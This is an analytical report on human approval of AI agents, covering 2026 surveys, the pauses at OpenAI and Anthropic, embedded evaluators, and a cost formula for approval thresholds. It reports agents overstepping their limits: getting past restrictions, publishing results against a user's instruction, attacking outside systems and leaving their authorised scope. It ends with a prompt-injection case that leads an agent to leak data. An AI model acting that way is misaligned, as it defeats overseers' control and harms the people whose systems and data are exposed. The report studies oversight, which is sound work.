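Many organisations want agents to run more of their IT but also want a person to approve the agents' actions. ITPro's *Enterprises aren't quite sold on autonomous IT operations* reports on a survey in which 90 per cent of respondents wanted agents to power autonomous IT operations within two years, but 77 per cent said their organisation hesitated to let AI make operational decisions without human approval. The survey covered 1,200 business decision-makers, IT leaders and technical specialists in seven countries, according to *Australian firms see AI IT gains but still demand oversight* (Lagonsin, 2026). In Australia, 84 per cent reported this hesitation.

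Riverbed, which sells software for monitoring and running IT systems, sponsored the survey. Help Net Security's *Riverbed introduces new Aternity tools for autonomous IT operations* (2026) describes products for letting AI take authorised actions and for monitoring how agents behave. Riverbed can therefore gain whether customers are ambitious or cautious about AI, so neither result goes against its interest.

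Marketing less easily explains the difference between groups of respondents. Forty-two per cent of all respondents were confident in their employer's governance and oversight of AI, but only 36 per cent of technical specialists were. The gap between leaders and specialists must be wider than six points, because the overall figure includes the specialists. If specialists made up a third of the sample, the figure for everyone else would be about 45 per cent.

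Help Net Security's *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* reports that specialists also favoured supervision more than leaders did, and rated their organisation's data less highly. Specialists deploy and run the systems, so they probably see failures that are never reported to the board. They may also prefer supervision because they worry about their jobs.

In Ivanti's survey, people with more experience of AI trusted it more, and practitioners who answered permission requests often became less careful. A specialist could want every important action supervised and still approve requests without reading them carefully when busy.

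Approval requests are also harder to judge when nobody knows how reliable the agent is. In Riverbed's survey, 51 per cent of respondents said they lacked enough oversight of their agents' performance and reliability. A reviewer who knew that an agent often failed at one kind of task could check those requests more closely. Without that information, she has to treat all requests alike or guess which ones need more attention.

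Dynatrace, another company that sells monitoring software, reports that a human verifies 69 per cent of agents' decisions. It also reports that 45 per cent of respondents cited difficulty defining when an agent may act without approval. "Verifies" could mean anything from checking a decision against the evidence to clicking a button, so the 69 per cent figure shows how often people are involved but not how much protection they provide.

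### When review can work

Defenders of human review can reply that most of these failures come from poor working conditions. A reviewer with enough time, the relevant information and the authority to stop the agent might do much better.

Ivanti's respondents offer some support. While 16 per cent said false AI output had reached live systems, 52 per cent said their team had caught such errors before they caused problems. About three-quarters of those who had seen these errors therefore said their team had caught them in time. This probably overstates how well review works, because people can't report errors they never noticed. Teams may also have caught some errors through testing or monitoring instead of at an approval step.

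One of the healthcare examples shows that review can leave most of the benefit intact. An assistant for programming deep brain stimulation, a treatment that uses implanted electrodes, cut a clinician's time per patient from 15 minutes to five. The clinician, who knows the field and has one patient to think about, still reviews the settings before they take effect and can reject them. The interviewee gave no error rates, so it isn't clear how many mistakes the review catches.

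The head of a healthcare start-up said that a small group of doctors tests each change to the product before its wider release. The doctors can concentrate because no patients are waiting for an answer. Testing complements approval of individual outputs but can't replace it, because a system that passes may still fail with an unusual patient.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest several ways to make approval more careful. A reviewer could write down her own decision before seeing the agent's, or review related actions together to understand their combined effect. Employers could rotate staff, enforce breaks and have staff regularly do the work without AI to keep the skills needed to judge it. The proposals draw on earlier research, but Mitchell and colleagues didn't test them together on people supervising agents. They also acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike systems that make them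 rely less on AI.

Their most useful proposal for a leader may be to plant known errors among the requests and see whether reviewers catch them. This would distinguish a careful reviewer with a good agent from a careless one who approves everything. An employer could also check whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same. But this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and it may stop working if staff know what is being measured, since a clerk judged on review time can leave each request open for a minute without reading it.

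Cutting the number of requests may improve reviews more than monitoring the reviewer. If the clerk at the kettle shop didn't have to approve small refunds, she would have time to open the order for each large one, read the customer's message and ring the warehouse if something looked wrong. She would still need to look at small refunds occasionally, or she might forget what an ordinary one looks like.

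## Leaders of AI companies: autonomy granted and withdrawn in 2026

The companies that build AI agents also use them, so their leaders have to decide how much their own agents may do alone. In 2026, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, gave agents a growing share of AI research. Both also held agents back after some went beyond what people had asked them to do.

The evidence consists of company posts, chief executives' essays and press reports. No researcher put the same questions to all these leaders or pressed them on vague answers. The leaders were also addressing customers, regulators, rivals and investors. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, so its leaders had financial reasons to sound capable and careful that autumn. Outsiders also cannot tell how many pauses the companies never announced.

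Public statements have some advantages over confidential interviews. They have names and dates attached, so readers can compare a promise with what the company did next. Several also describe failures that the company would probably have preferred to keep quiet, which makes those parts more credible.

### How the companies define their agents' autonomy

On 6 September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI has delegated these tasks but left the main decisions to people, who still choose what to research, which results to follow up, and when to scale up, pause or release a system. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

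The company's usage data fit this description fairly well, since high-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what its agents wrote. But the amount of text is a poor measure of influence, because one sentence recommending the next experiment could affect the research more than a thousand lines of code.

The agents also needed more help than the word "automated" suggests. Over about six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Agents therefore finished fewer than half of these successful tasks alone, and an even smaller share of all the tasks of that length they attempted, because some failed. A one-line answer to an agent's question counts as an intervention, just as an hour spent fixing its work does.

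By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 workdays per workday of human labour. An average researcher would have had about 25 hours of agent activity to supervise in an eight-hour day. She couldn't have approved every action, so she was at best on the loop for much of the work.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. The figure comes from its R&D Automation Index, which sorts work into levels of automation. "Leads" refers to the level Anthropic calls AL4, where Claude leads the work and people supervise it.

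The 26 per cent figure therefore doesn't mean that a quarter of Anthropic's research runs without people, or that Claude chooses a quarter of the company's goals. Anthropic also used its own models to rate the work, so the same blind spot could affect both the work and its rating.

In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argued that only evidence from inside AI companies, not public benchmarks, can show how much AI speeds up its own development. The post included a simpler scale, which The Decoder describes as running from purely human programming, through chatbots, to systems that could train themselves entirely. Anthropic placed itself on a path where efficiency keeps rising but people still control the direction. Code review by its staff had already become the bottleneck, much as checking refunds would at a shop whose agent suddenly handled ten times as many.

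These measures can't show which company gives its agents more autonomy. OpenAI defines its intern by the length and clarity of a task, while Anthropic's index estimates a share of all research work. A company could have an excellent intern and still let it lead very little of that work.

### Pauses and restarts

The companies announced the following limits on their own systems, or the press reported them.

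| When, in 2026 | What the company held back | What prompted it | When it could end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 20 July | OpenAI: internal use of a long-running model | Unwanted behaviour that earlier tests had missed | After new safeguards did well on a replay of earlier cases |
| July and August | OpenAI: some training of its latest models | Agents had compromised its research systems | After two weeks for one kind of training, with stronger controls |
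| August | Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | Came after incidents in security tests | After several weeks |
| September | OpenAI: training and tool use of its most capable models | An agent got past a limit on internet access | When OpenAI was confident in additional safeguards |
| September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Partly, failure to stay reliably within its authorised scope | Open-ended |
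| November | Anthropic: the start of training for its next model | A wish to improve security and alignment | After at least six weeks |

In each case the company made the decision itself. OpenAI uses "we" throughout its two posts about the summer and doesn't name the person who ordered a pause or allowed a restart. A British bank would have had to record which senior manager was responsible for that area.

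OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives the fullest account of a restart. The company had let some staff use a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often looked for a way past it. In one case, the model published its results because the public instructions for the task said to, even though its user had told it to share them only inside the company.

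OpenAI paused access and concluded that approving individual actions wasn't enough, because a series of acceptable steps can lead to a result nobody would approve. It added a monitor that tracks the work as a whole and can pause it when it detects something suspicious. The user then reviews what happened and decides whether the model may continue. A person is therefore on the loop most of the time and in the loop when the monitor pauses the work.

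Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. This test is a better basis for a restart than general confidence, but it is stronger evidence about failures OpenAI already knew about than about new ones, and the model didn't necessarily repeat its earlier behaviour in the replay. The approach resembles AWS's advice to keep new agents on probation, except that OpenAI had already withdrawn this model's access once.

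OpenAI published this account on 20 July and said it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access. On the same day, it shut down a service used for training because it had discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. OpenAI's statement can still be true, since it concerned limited use of one model, but good results from that monitored use were clearly weak evidence of how safe its other agents were.

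The July discovery was part of the Hugging Face incident, named after the platform for sharing AI models that OpenAI's agents attacked without being asked to. OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. Some other work restarted under tighter controls, and some stayed paused. The largest planned training run was delayed until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

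A separate restriction shows how little pausing work on one model may slow a company down. On 7 August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its new model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities. It confined work on the model to more secure environments, which probably made that work safer. OpenAI reports that the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent in the following week. But the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the fall. These figures imply that the total allocation fell by only about 2 per cent.

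The September pause was broader. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, a September 2026 report by the Press Trust of India, attributes it to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot despite a restriction. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident it had additional safeguards, a judgment it would make itself.

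Later that month, Reuters reported, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. One reason was that the model didn't reliably stay within what its users had authorised it to do. Practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' study had the same complaint about an agent that changed projects outside its task.

The maker of a model needs a stricter standard for how often agents exceed their scope than any single customer does. Suppose an agent does so once in 10,000 tasks. A shop that uses it to process 20 refunds a day would see this about once in 500 working days, and might reasonably accept the risk. If the maker's customers together gave the model ten million tasks a day, it would happen about 1,000 times a day.

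### What Anthropic held back

In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached real organisations during misconfigured security tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. A training environment is a simulated workplace where a model practises tasks and receives rewards. Pausing the riskier ones limits what a model can do while it is still learning, before a customer sets an approval threshold for it.

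Anthropic announced another delay in November. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that the company moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to January. Anthropic said it would use the time to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend).

Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new model to improve future ones, which directly limits the new model's autonomy. Tech Trenches points out that research on alignment, security and safety is exempt, and that Anthropic decides which projects count as safety research. The boundary could be hard to draw, because a project that makes a model better at following long instructions would improve safety but would probably also make the model more capable.

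Tech Trenches also objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when training starts. It still believes Anthropic postponed something, because the share prospectus filed on 26 October had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. The prospectus described the delay as protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. It also warned investors that safety measures could slow the company relative to its competitors.

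Anthropic now waits 14 days, but it wants American law to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90. This need not be hypocritical, since a company that waits alone loses ground to its rivals, while a legal requirement would delay them too. The difference gives a rough idea of how much caution Anthropic thinks it can manage alone.

### Should the whole industry slow down?

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, for two reasons. First, AI had begun to help build its successors, and this recursive self-improvement could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. Second, he thought a group of agents that behaved as badly as those in the Hugging Face incident but were more capable could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months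 such a group might be able to take over much of the internet's computing equipment.

Amodei explained why he hadn't supported earlier calls for a pause. He wrote that models in 2023 were too weak to act as coherent agents, so researchers could have learned little about how agents go wrong. Now they can study these failures directly, and he thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. His argument depends on companies using the time for safety research. If they used it to prepare a larger training run, the later model might be no safer and would be a bigger jump in capability.

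Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and that outsiders would confirm they had. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely.

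Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also promised to give outside evaluators the access that Amodei had proposed, but this promise set no limit on the speed of OpenAI's work. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* similarly says that he endorsed pacing but not Amodei's whole plan. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules a few days before Altman's reply.

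Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right" but seems to have had a different approach in mind. He thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would protect customers from a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, but it wouldn't have prevented the incidents that led to OpenAI's pauses, because those happened while the company was testing, training or using models internally.

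Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in September 2026. On this view, a responsible company can hold back a dangerous model without waiting for its rivals to agree.

The year's events partly support Zuckerberg, since OpenAI and Anthropic also held models back on their own. In October, Amodei said Anthropic had held back the release of its Mythos model between February and June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead.

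The reply is that competition keeps such delays short. Anthropic argued in June that a pause by one company would only change who leads, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic's own six-week delay is about 6 to 12 per cent of the one or two years that Amodei wanted the industry to gain. Zuckerberg's approach may be enough when a company finds a specific fault it can fix in a few weeks, but it does much less about Amodei's main worry, that capability is growing faster than safety research across all the companies.

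Commercial interest doesn't show who is right. A slowdown could protect the leading companies from challengers, and Amodei openly says coordination would let them do safety work without losing their commercial advantage. But a company trying to catch up benefits if there is no agreement.

The leaders may not be able to arrange a slowdown. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the proposal, but that President Trump rejected a slowdown and China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI. Quartz (2026) reports that in June, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had compared AI development to a car with a gas pedal and no brake. The pauses that followed suggest that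 each company can slow its own development, though nobody can slow the whole industry.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

So far, the companies have mostly judged their own limits. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) notes that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the assessment. In most of the pauses, the company that would lose money by waiting also decided when it was safe to resume. Amodei accepts part of the objection to companies judging themselves. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes him as writing that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

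Amodei's main proposal is embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

Outsiders had already reviewed some of the companies' claims, but without working in their offices. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, using evidence that included five passages missing from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions. Evaluators who work this way have to know what to ask, so they can miss unmentioned problems that an evaluator based in the company's offices could come across.

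On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had received office space, company computers and access to internal systems. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the company is developing three tiers of access.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, which works on biological risks |
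| Second | More information | Without approval, but Anthropic can redact some details | None named |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed. This makes it harder for the company to hide a bad result, because the objection would attract attention. Readers still couldn't tell whether the missing passage concerned a trade secret or a serious risk.

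These terms resulted from a dispute. Both companies had promised evaluators editorial independence, but as late as 5 October they were seeking strict control over publication, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. By 8 October, Anthropic's position had apparently softened. Anthropic said the description didn't fit all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over full reports. The companies feared that evaluators might carry secrets to rivals, and one measure under discussion was having company staff watch them work. An employee might hesitate to report a problem to an evaluator with a colleague listening. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff.

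Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* lists customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers and the architecture of the models as off limits to the evaluators, though Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details when there is a strong reason. thezvi concludes that the companies are doing something useful but haven't delivered the full employee-like access they promised.

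Independence is another difficulty, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR takes no money from AI companies, which makes it fairly independent. Faculty, another evaluator working with Anthropic, belongs to Accenture. Tom's Hardware reports that Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together. Even if Faculty's staff are honest, a harsh report could harm their parent company's business, a conflict that also arises in financial auditing.

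"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He pointed out that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was much more positive and hoped the arrangement would become standard. Six people checking work at random could find a common problem, as the German housing office could by rechecking 60 applications, but they could easily miss a single serious incident.

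Even a well-staffed team would provide oversight without control. Under the published terms, METR may inspect and report, but it has no stated power to stop a training run or block a model's release. Unlike a bank examiner, whose regulator can impose penalties, METR has to rely on publicity, which works only if customers, investors or officials react to what it publishes.

With access to Anthropic's internal systems, METR should be able to see roughly when pretraining starts and whether staff use a new model for capability research during its first 14 days. That could answer the objection that nobody can check Anthropic's calendar. The exemption for safety research would be harder to check, because evaluators would need to judge what a project was for. OpenAI had also made promises, but Tom's Hardware reported in mid-October that it hadn't yet presented its own plan for embedded evaluators.

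Amodei now wants the law to require embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing, audits, limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. thezvi supports independent audits of risk reports but suspects that a reluctant company could satisfy any such requirement only on paper. A waiting period is easier to enforce than a duty to assess risk well, because an inspector can check how many days have passed. But the law would have to define when a model is finished, or a company could keep training it slightly and use it for research in the meantime.

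## Working out an approval threshold from the leaders' reasons

Any company that uses AI agents has to decide which of the agents' actions a person must approve. The leaders in the earlier cases gave fairly consistent reasons for these decisions but very few numbers. A simple formula can turn their reasons into a threshold and show what a company would have to measure.

### From reasons to a rule

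| Symbol | Meaning | The leaders' reason behind it |
|---|---|---|
| p | The chance that an action is wrong | Trust in the agent |
| L | The loss if a wrong action goes through | How serious an error would be |
| q | The share of wrong actions that a reviewer catches | Whether a person can check the output |
| c | The cost of reviewing one action, including delay | Slow approval |
| b | What the agent saves on one action, compared with a person doing the work | Speed and staff time |

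Three of the four variables in IMA India's study appear here as p, L and q. The fourth, regulation, is left out because a company can't trade a legal duty for a saving.

If the agent acts alone, the expected loss from each action is pL. With approval, the reviewer misses a share 1 − q of the wrong actions, so the expected cost is p(1 − q)L + c. Approval is therefore cheaper than acting alone when

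p(1 − q)L + c < pL, which simplifies to qpL > c.

In words, the loss that the review prevents must be larger than the cost of the review.

Even then, it may be cheaper to leave the work to a person. Using the agent with approval saves money only if p(1 − q)L + c < b, where b is what the company saves by using the agent instead of a person. This version assumes that a person doing the work makes no mistakes, that reviewers never refuse a good action and that a caught mistake costs nothing.

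The comparison isn't new. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives an equivalent condition for software that reads invoices and bank statements. He concludes that a single confidence threshold generally won't suit every item on a document, because errors differ in what they cost and how easily people catch them. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies a simpler model, dating from at least 1977, to AI answers. If an answer has a 30 per cent chance of being faulty, a review is worthwhile when it costs 20 per cent of the loss it would prevent, but not when it costs 40 per cent. That model assumes the review prevents the whole loss, so q is 100 per cent.

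### A refund example

All the numbers in this example are invented. The kettle shop's agent gets 2 per cent of refunds wrong, and a clerk catches 80 per cent of those. Each approval costs $4 in staff time and delay, and using the agent saves $6 per refund. If the shop can't recover a wrong refund, L is the amount refunded.

Approval is worthwhile when 0.8 × 0.02 × L exceeds $4, which means L is above $250. Using the agent with approval stops being worthwhile when 0.02 × 0.2 × L + $4 reaches $6, which happens when L is $500. So the agent should act alone on refunds below $250, need approval between $250 and $500, and leave larger refunds to a person. The table gives the expected cost of each arrangement for three refunds, counting the lost $6 saving as the cost of having a person do the work.

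| Refund | Agent acts alone | Agent acts with approval | Person does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | **$2.00** | $4.40 | $6.00 |
| $400 | $8.00 | **$5.60** | $6.00 |
| $800 | $16.00 | $7.20 | **$6.00** |

Doctors use a similar rule to decide whether to test or treat a patient. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes two thresholds that Pauker and Kassirer proposed for cases where the available test is imperfect. If the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, the doctor neither tests nor treats. If it is above the upper threshold, the doctor treats without testing. Between the two, the doctor orders the test. Like the test, a clerk's review is useful only when it is accurate enough to rely on and its result could change what happens.

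The shop's thresholds move when its circumstances change.

| Change | Agent acts alone below | Person approves up to |
|---|---|---|
| None | $250 | $500 |
| The agent's error rate falls to 1% | $500 | $1,000 |
| The shop can recover half of any wrong refund | $500 | $1,000 |
| Approval costs $2 instead of $4 | $125 | $1,000 |

The last row is relevant to the AWS executives' complaints about delay. If approval were cheaper, the shop would ask for it more often, but would also let the agent handle refunds that it would otherwise leave to a person.

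A dollar limit is only a convenient approximation, because some refunds are more doubtful than others. More precisely, the shop should ask for approval when the expected loss, pL, is between $5 and $10. A $60 refund with a 10 per cent chance of being wrong has an expected loss of $6, so a clerk should look at it. A $400 refund with a 1 per cent chance of being wrong has an expected loss of $4, so the agent can pay it alone.

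A company that is better at telling doubtful cases from safe ones can need much less human review. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care had developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each agent stated how confident it was, and the researchers worked out which answers should go to a clinician for agent and clinician together to be right 76 per cent of the time. Two of the systems were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8 and 72.5 per cent, but the first needed human review of 39.2 per cent of its answers to reach the target, and the second only 29.6 per cent. A leader who chose the first system for its slightly higher average accuracy would therefore have needed more staff to review its answers.

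### How good the reviewer has to be

The shop's approval band runs from c/(qp) to (b − c)/(p(1 − q)). It exists only if the first figure is below the second, which simplifies to q > c/b. With a $4 approval and a $6 saving, the clerk must catch more than two-thirds of the wrong refunds. A less reliable agent lowers both thresholds, but the clerk must still catch the same share of errors because the agent's error rate, p, cancels out of the condition.

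If the clerk catches only 50 per cent, approval would beat acting alone only above $400, but using the agent with approval would save money only below $200, so no amount would justify approval. The agent should then act alone up to $300, where its expected loss equals the $6 saving, and a person should handle everything larger. Compared with the original example, the shop now lets the agent act alone between $250 and $300, because approval there would cost more than the losses it prevents. It also stops using the agent between $300 and $500.

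*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) reaches a similar result for a robot that can ask a person what went wrong before attempting a repair. The paper assumes that the person is right 80 per cent of the time, unhelpful 15 per cent and wrong 5 per cent. If the penalty for asking is 1 unit, the robot should ask unless it is at least 82 per cent sure of its own diagnosis. This threshold falls to 24 per cent when the penalty is 6 units, and at 10 units the robot should never ask.

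*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what q might be in practice. In its experiment, 80 volunteers each used one of four approval screens and together made 960 decisions about an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen contained | Bad requests caught | Good requests refused | Median time |
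|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the action's combined effect stated in one place | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

A shop that needed its clerk to catch two-thirds of the errors would gain nothing from approval with either of the simpler screens. The screen with the log would barely be good enough. It takes about 17 seconds longer than the simplest screen, which adds only 14 cents to each approval at a wage of $30 an hour.

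However, the formula leaves out the good requests that reviewers refuse, and these matter more when errors are rare. Of 1,000 refunds at the shop, 980 are correct. A clerk who refused 14.2 per cent of those would turn away about 139 honest customers while catching about 15 of the 20 wrong refunds. If each mistaken refusal cost $5 to put right, the average cost of an approval would rise by about 70 cents. That increase and the extra 14 cents of staff time would together remove the approval band, even with the best screen.

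The shop's clerk probably wouldn't behave quite like the volunteers, because someone who sees one bad request in 50, instead of one in two, may refuse fewer good requests and miss more bad ones. The comparison between the two best screens is also uncertain. After adjustment, the combined statement cut approvals of bad requests by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from a 19.7-point cut to a 3.8-point rise.

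Leaders shouldn't ask reviewers to estimate q themselves. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure, because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence of the specific defect. Planting known errors among the requests, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest, would give the shop a figure for q to use in the formula.

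### How many approvals staff can handle

The formula treats each refund separately, but the same clerk has to review them all. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states that the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs must not exceed the reviewers' available time. Beyond that limit, some items go unreviewed or each gets a poorer review.

At three minutes each, 1,000 approvals take 50 hours, which is more than a full-time clerk works in a week, while 100 take five hours. If the shop gave its clerk five hours for all 1,000, she would have 18 seconds for each, about as long as the volunteers took with the simplest screen. Her catch rate might well fall below two-thirds, and the approvals would then not be worth paying for.

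Raising the threshold is often a cheap way to avoid this. Requiring approval for a $300 refund saves the shop only 80 cents on average. If many requests fall between $250 and $300, the shop could stop reviewing them, lose at most 80 cents on each on average, and give its clerk more time for the rest. Small errors in the threshold therefore cost little, so a company needn't calculate it very precisely.

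A company might also find that no threshold works. Lonkar sets limits on both reviewers' hours and the error rate. If no threshold satisfies both, he concludes that the system doesn't qualify to run without review of every case. A project team that has already promised the savings will be tempted to relax the limits after seeing the test results, and he warns against doing so.

### The consequence-and-reversibility grid

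Many companies won't have good figures for p, q or L, so they may prefer a rule that needs only rough judgements. In an article for the Financial Express, Sandhya Arun, chief technology officer of the IT services company Wipro, asks how serious an error in each action would be, and how quickly, cheaply and completely the company could undo it. She uses the answers to define four settings, and the table adds examples from the shop.

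| | Easy to reverse | Hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| **Serious consequences** | The agent may act within limits if the company can detect errors and roll them back. Example: changing prices across the website | A person must authorise the action. Example: a $900 refund to a bank account |
| **Minor consequences** | The agent acts alone within tested limits. Example: labelling a customer's message | Narrow permissions and a check before the action. Example: e-mailing a delivery date |

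The grid and the formula mostly agree, because both consequence and reversibility affect L. A $900 refund paid as store credit, which the shop could cancel before the customer spent it, might have an expected L of only $90, so the agent could pay it without approval. Arun points out that reversing an action doesn't necessarily repair the harm, so L should include any harm that remains. The shop can restore its prices in a minute, but it may still have to honour orders that customers placed at the wrong prices.

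The two approaches differ on the most serious actions. Arun requires a person to authorise them, whereas under the formula a person should handle the largest refunds from the start, because a clerk who only approved them would still miss too many errors. The grid also doesn't address how good the reviewer is, so a company could follow it and still have its $900 refunds approved by someone who catches half of the mistakes. Arun does separately advise companies to give reviewers enough evidence and authority to intervene.

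The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, takes a similar approach. Human oversight is the last of ten principles in its companion report on agents. According to the report, people can't approve every action in a long chain, so they should make decisions at defined points that depend on the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. If an agent proves reliable, its operators can relax the approval requirements. Similarly, better evidence of a low p raises the thresholds in the formula.

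Sensitivity is a useful addition to Arun's questions. An agent that reads a customer's medical note to decide whether a kettle was unsafe might do no financial damage and change nothing, but the customer could still object to the agent reading the note.

The Singapore Consensus also includes monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted oversight, whereas the basic formula offers only approval or no review. Monitoring is easy to add to the formula. Suppose a supervisor reads the refund log each evening, which costs $1 per refund, and recovers 40 per cent of the money lost to errors. The expected cost is then 0.012L + $1, which gives the shop four bands instead of three.

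| Refund | Cheapest arrangement |
|---|---|
| Below $125 | Human out of the loop |
| $125 to $375 | Human on the loop |
| $375 to $500 | Human in the loop |
| Above $500 | A person does the work |

Monitoring now covers half of the original approval band and some of the refunds that the agent used to handle without review. A leader who considers only approval or full autonomy may therefore require approval for many actions that a supervisor could monitor more cheaply. The advantage of monitoring depends on being able to recover the money, so it would be much smaller for an agent that sends e-mails.

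### Where the rule fails

**Unknown error rates.** A shop that tested its agent on 300 refunds and found no errors might set the error rate p at zero, and the formula would then let the agent pay a refund of any size alone. Lonkar proves that a run without errors never justifies an upper limit of zero on the error rate. At 95 per cent confidence, 300 error-free cases lower that limit only to about 1 per cent, and it takes about 2,995 to reach 0.1 per cent. The usual fix is to use this upper limit in the formula instead of the observed rate. The agent could then act alone below $500 after 300 error-free cases, and below about $5,000 after 2,995.

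Even these limits assume that the cases are independent and resemble future ones. Lonkar warns that invoices from a single supplier's template aren't independent. The shop's future refunds could also differ from past ones, because dishonest customers will start claiming $249 if they learn that nobody looks at refunds below $250. Random checks of small refunds would help the shop notice this.

A company can also avoid relying on any single estimate. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an agent escalates if its chance of success looks too low, the action is on a list of irreversible actions, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. An overconfident agent would still have to stop at the spending limit.

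The formula works for many small actions whose losses add up, because the savings add up too. It fails when individually harmless steps combine to cause harm. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and several steps later it asks for approval to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only the final request has little reason to refuse it.

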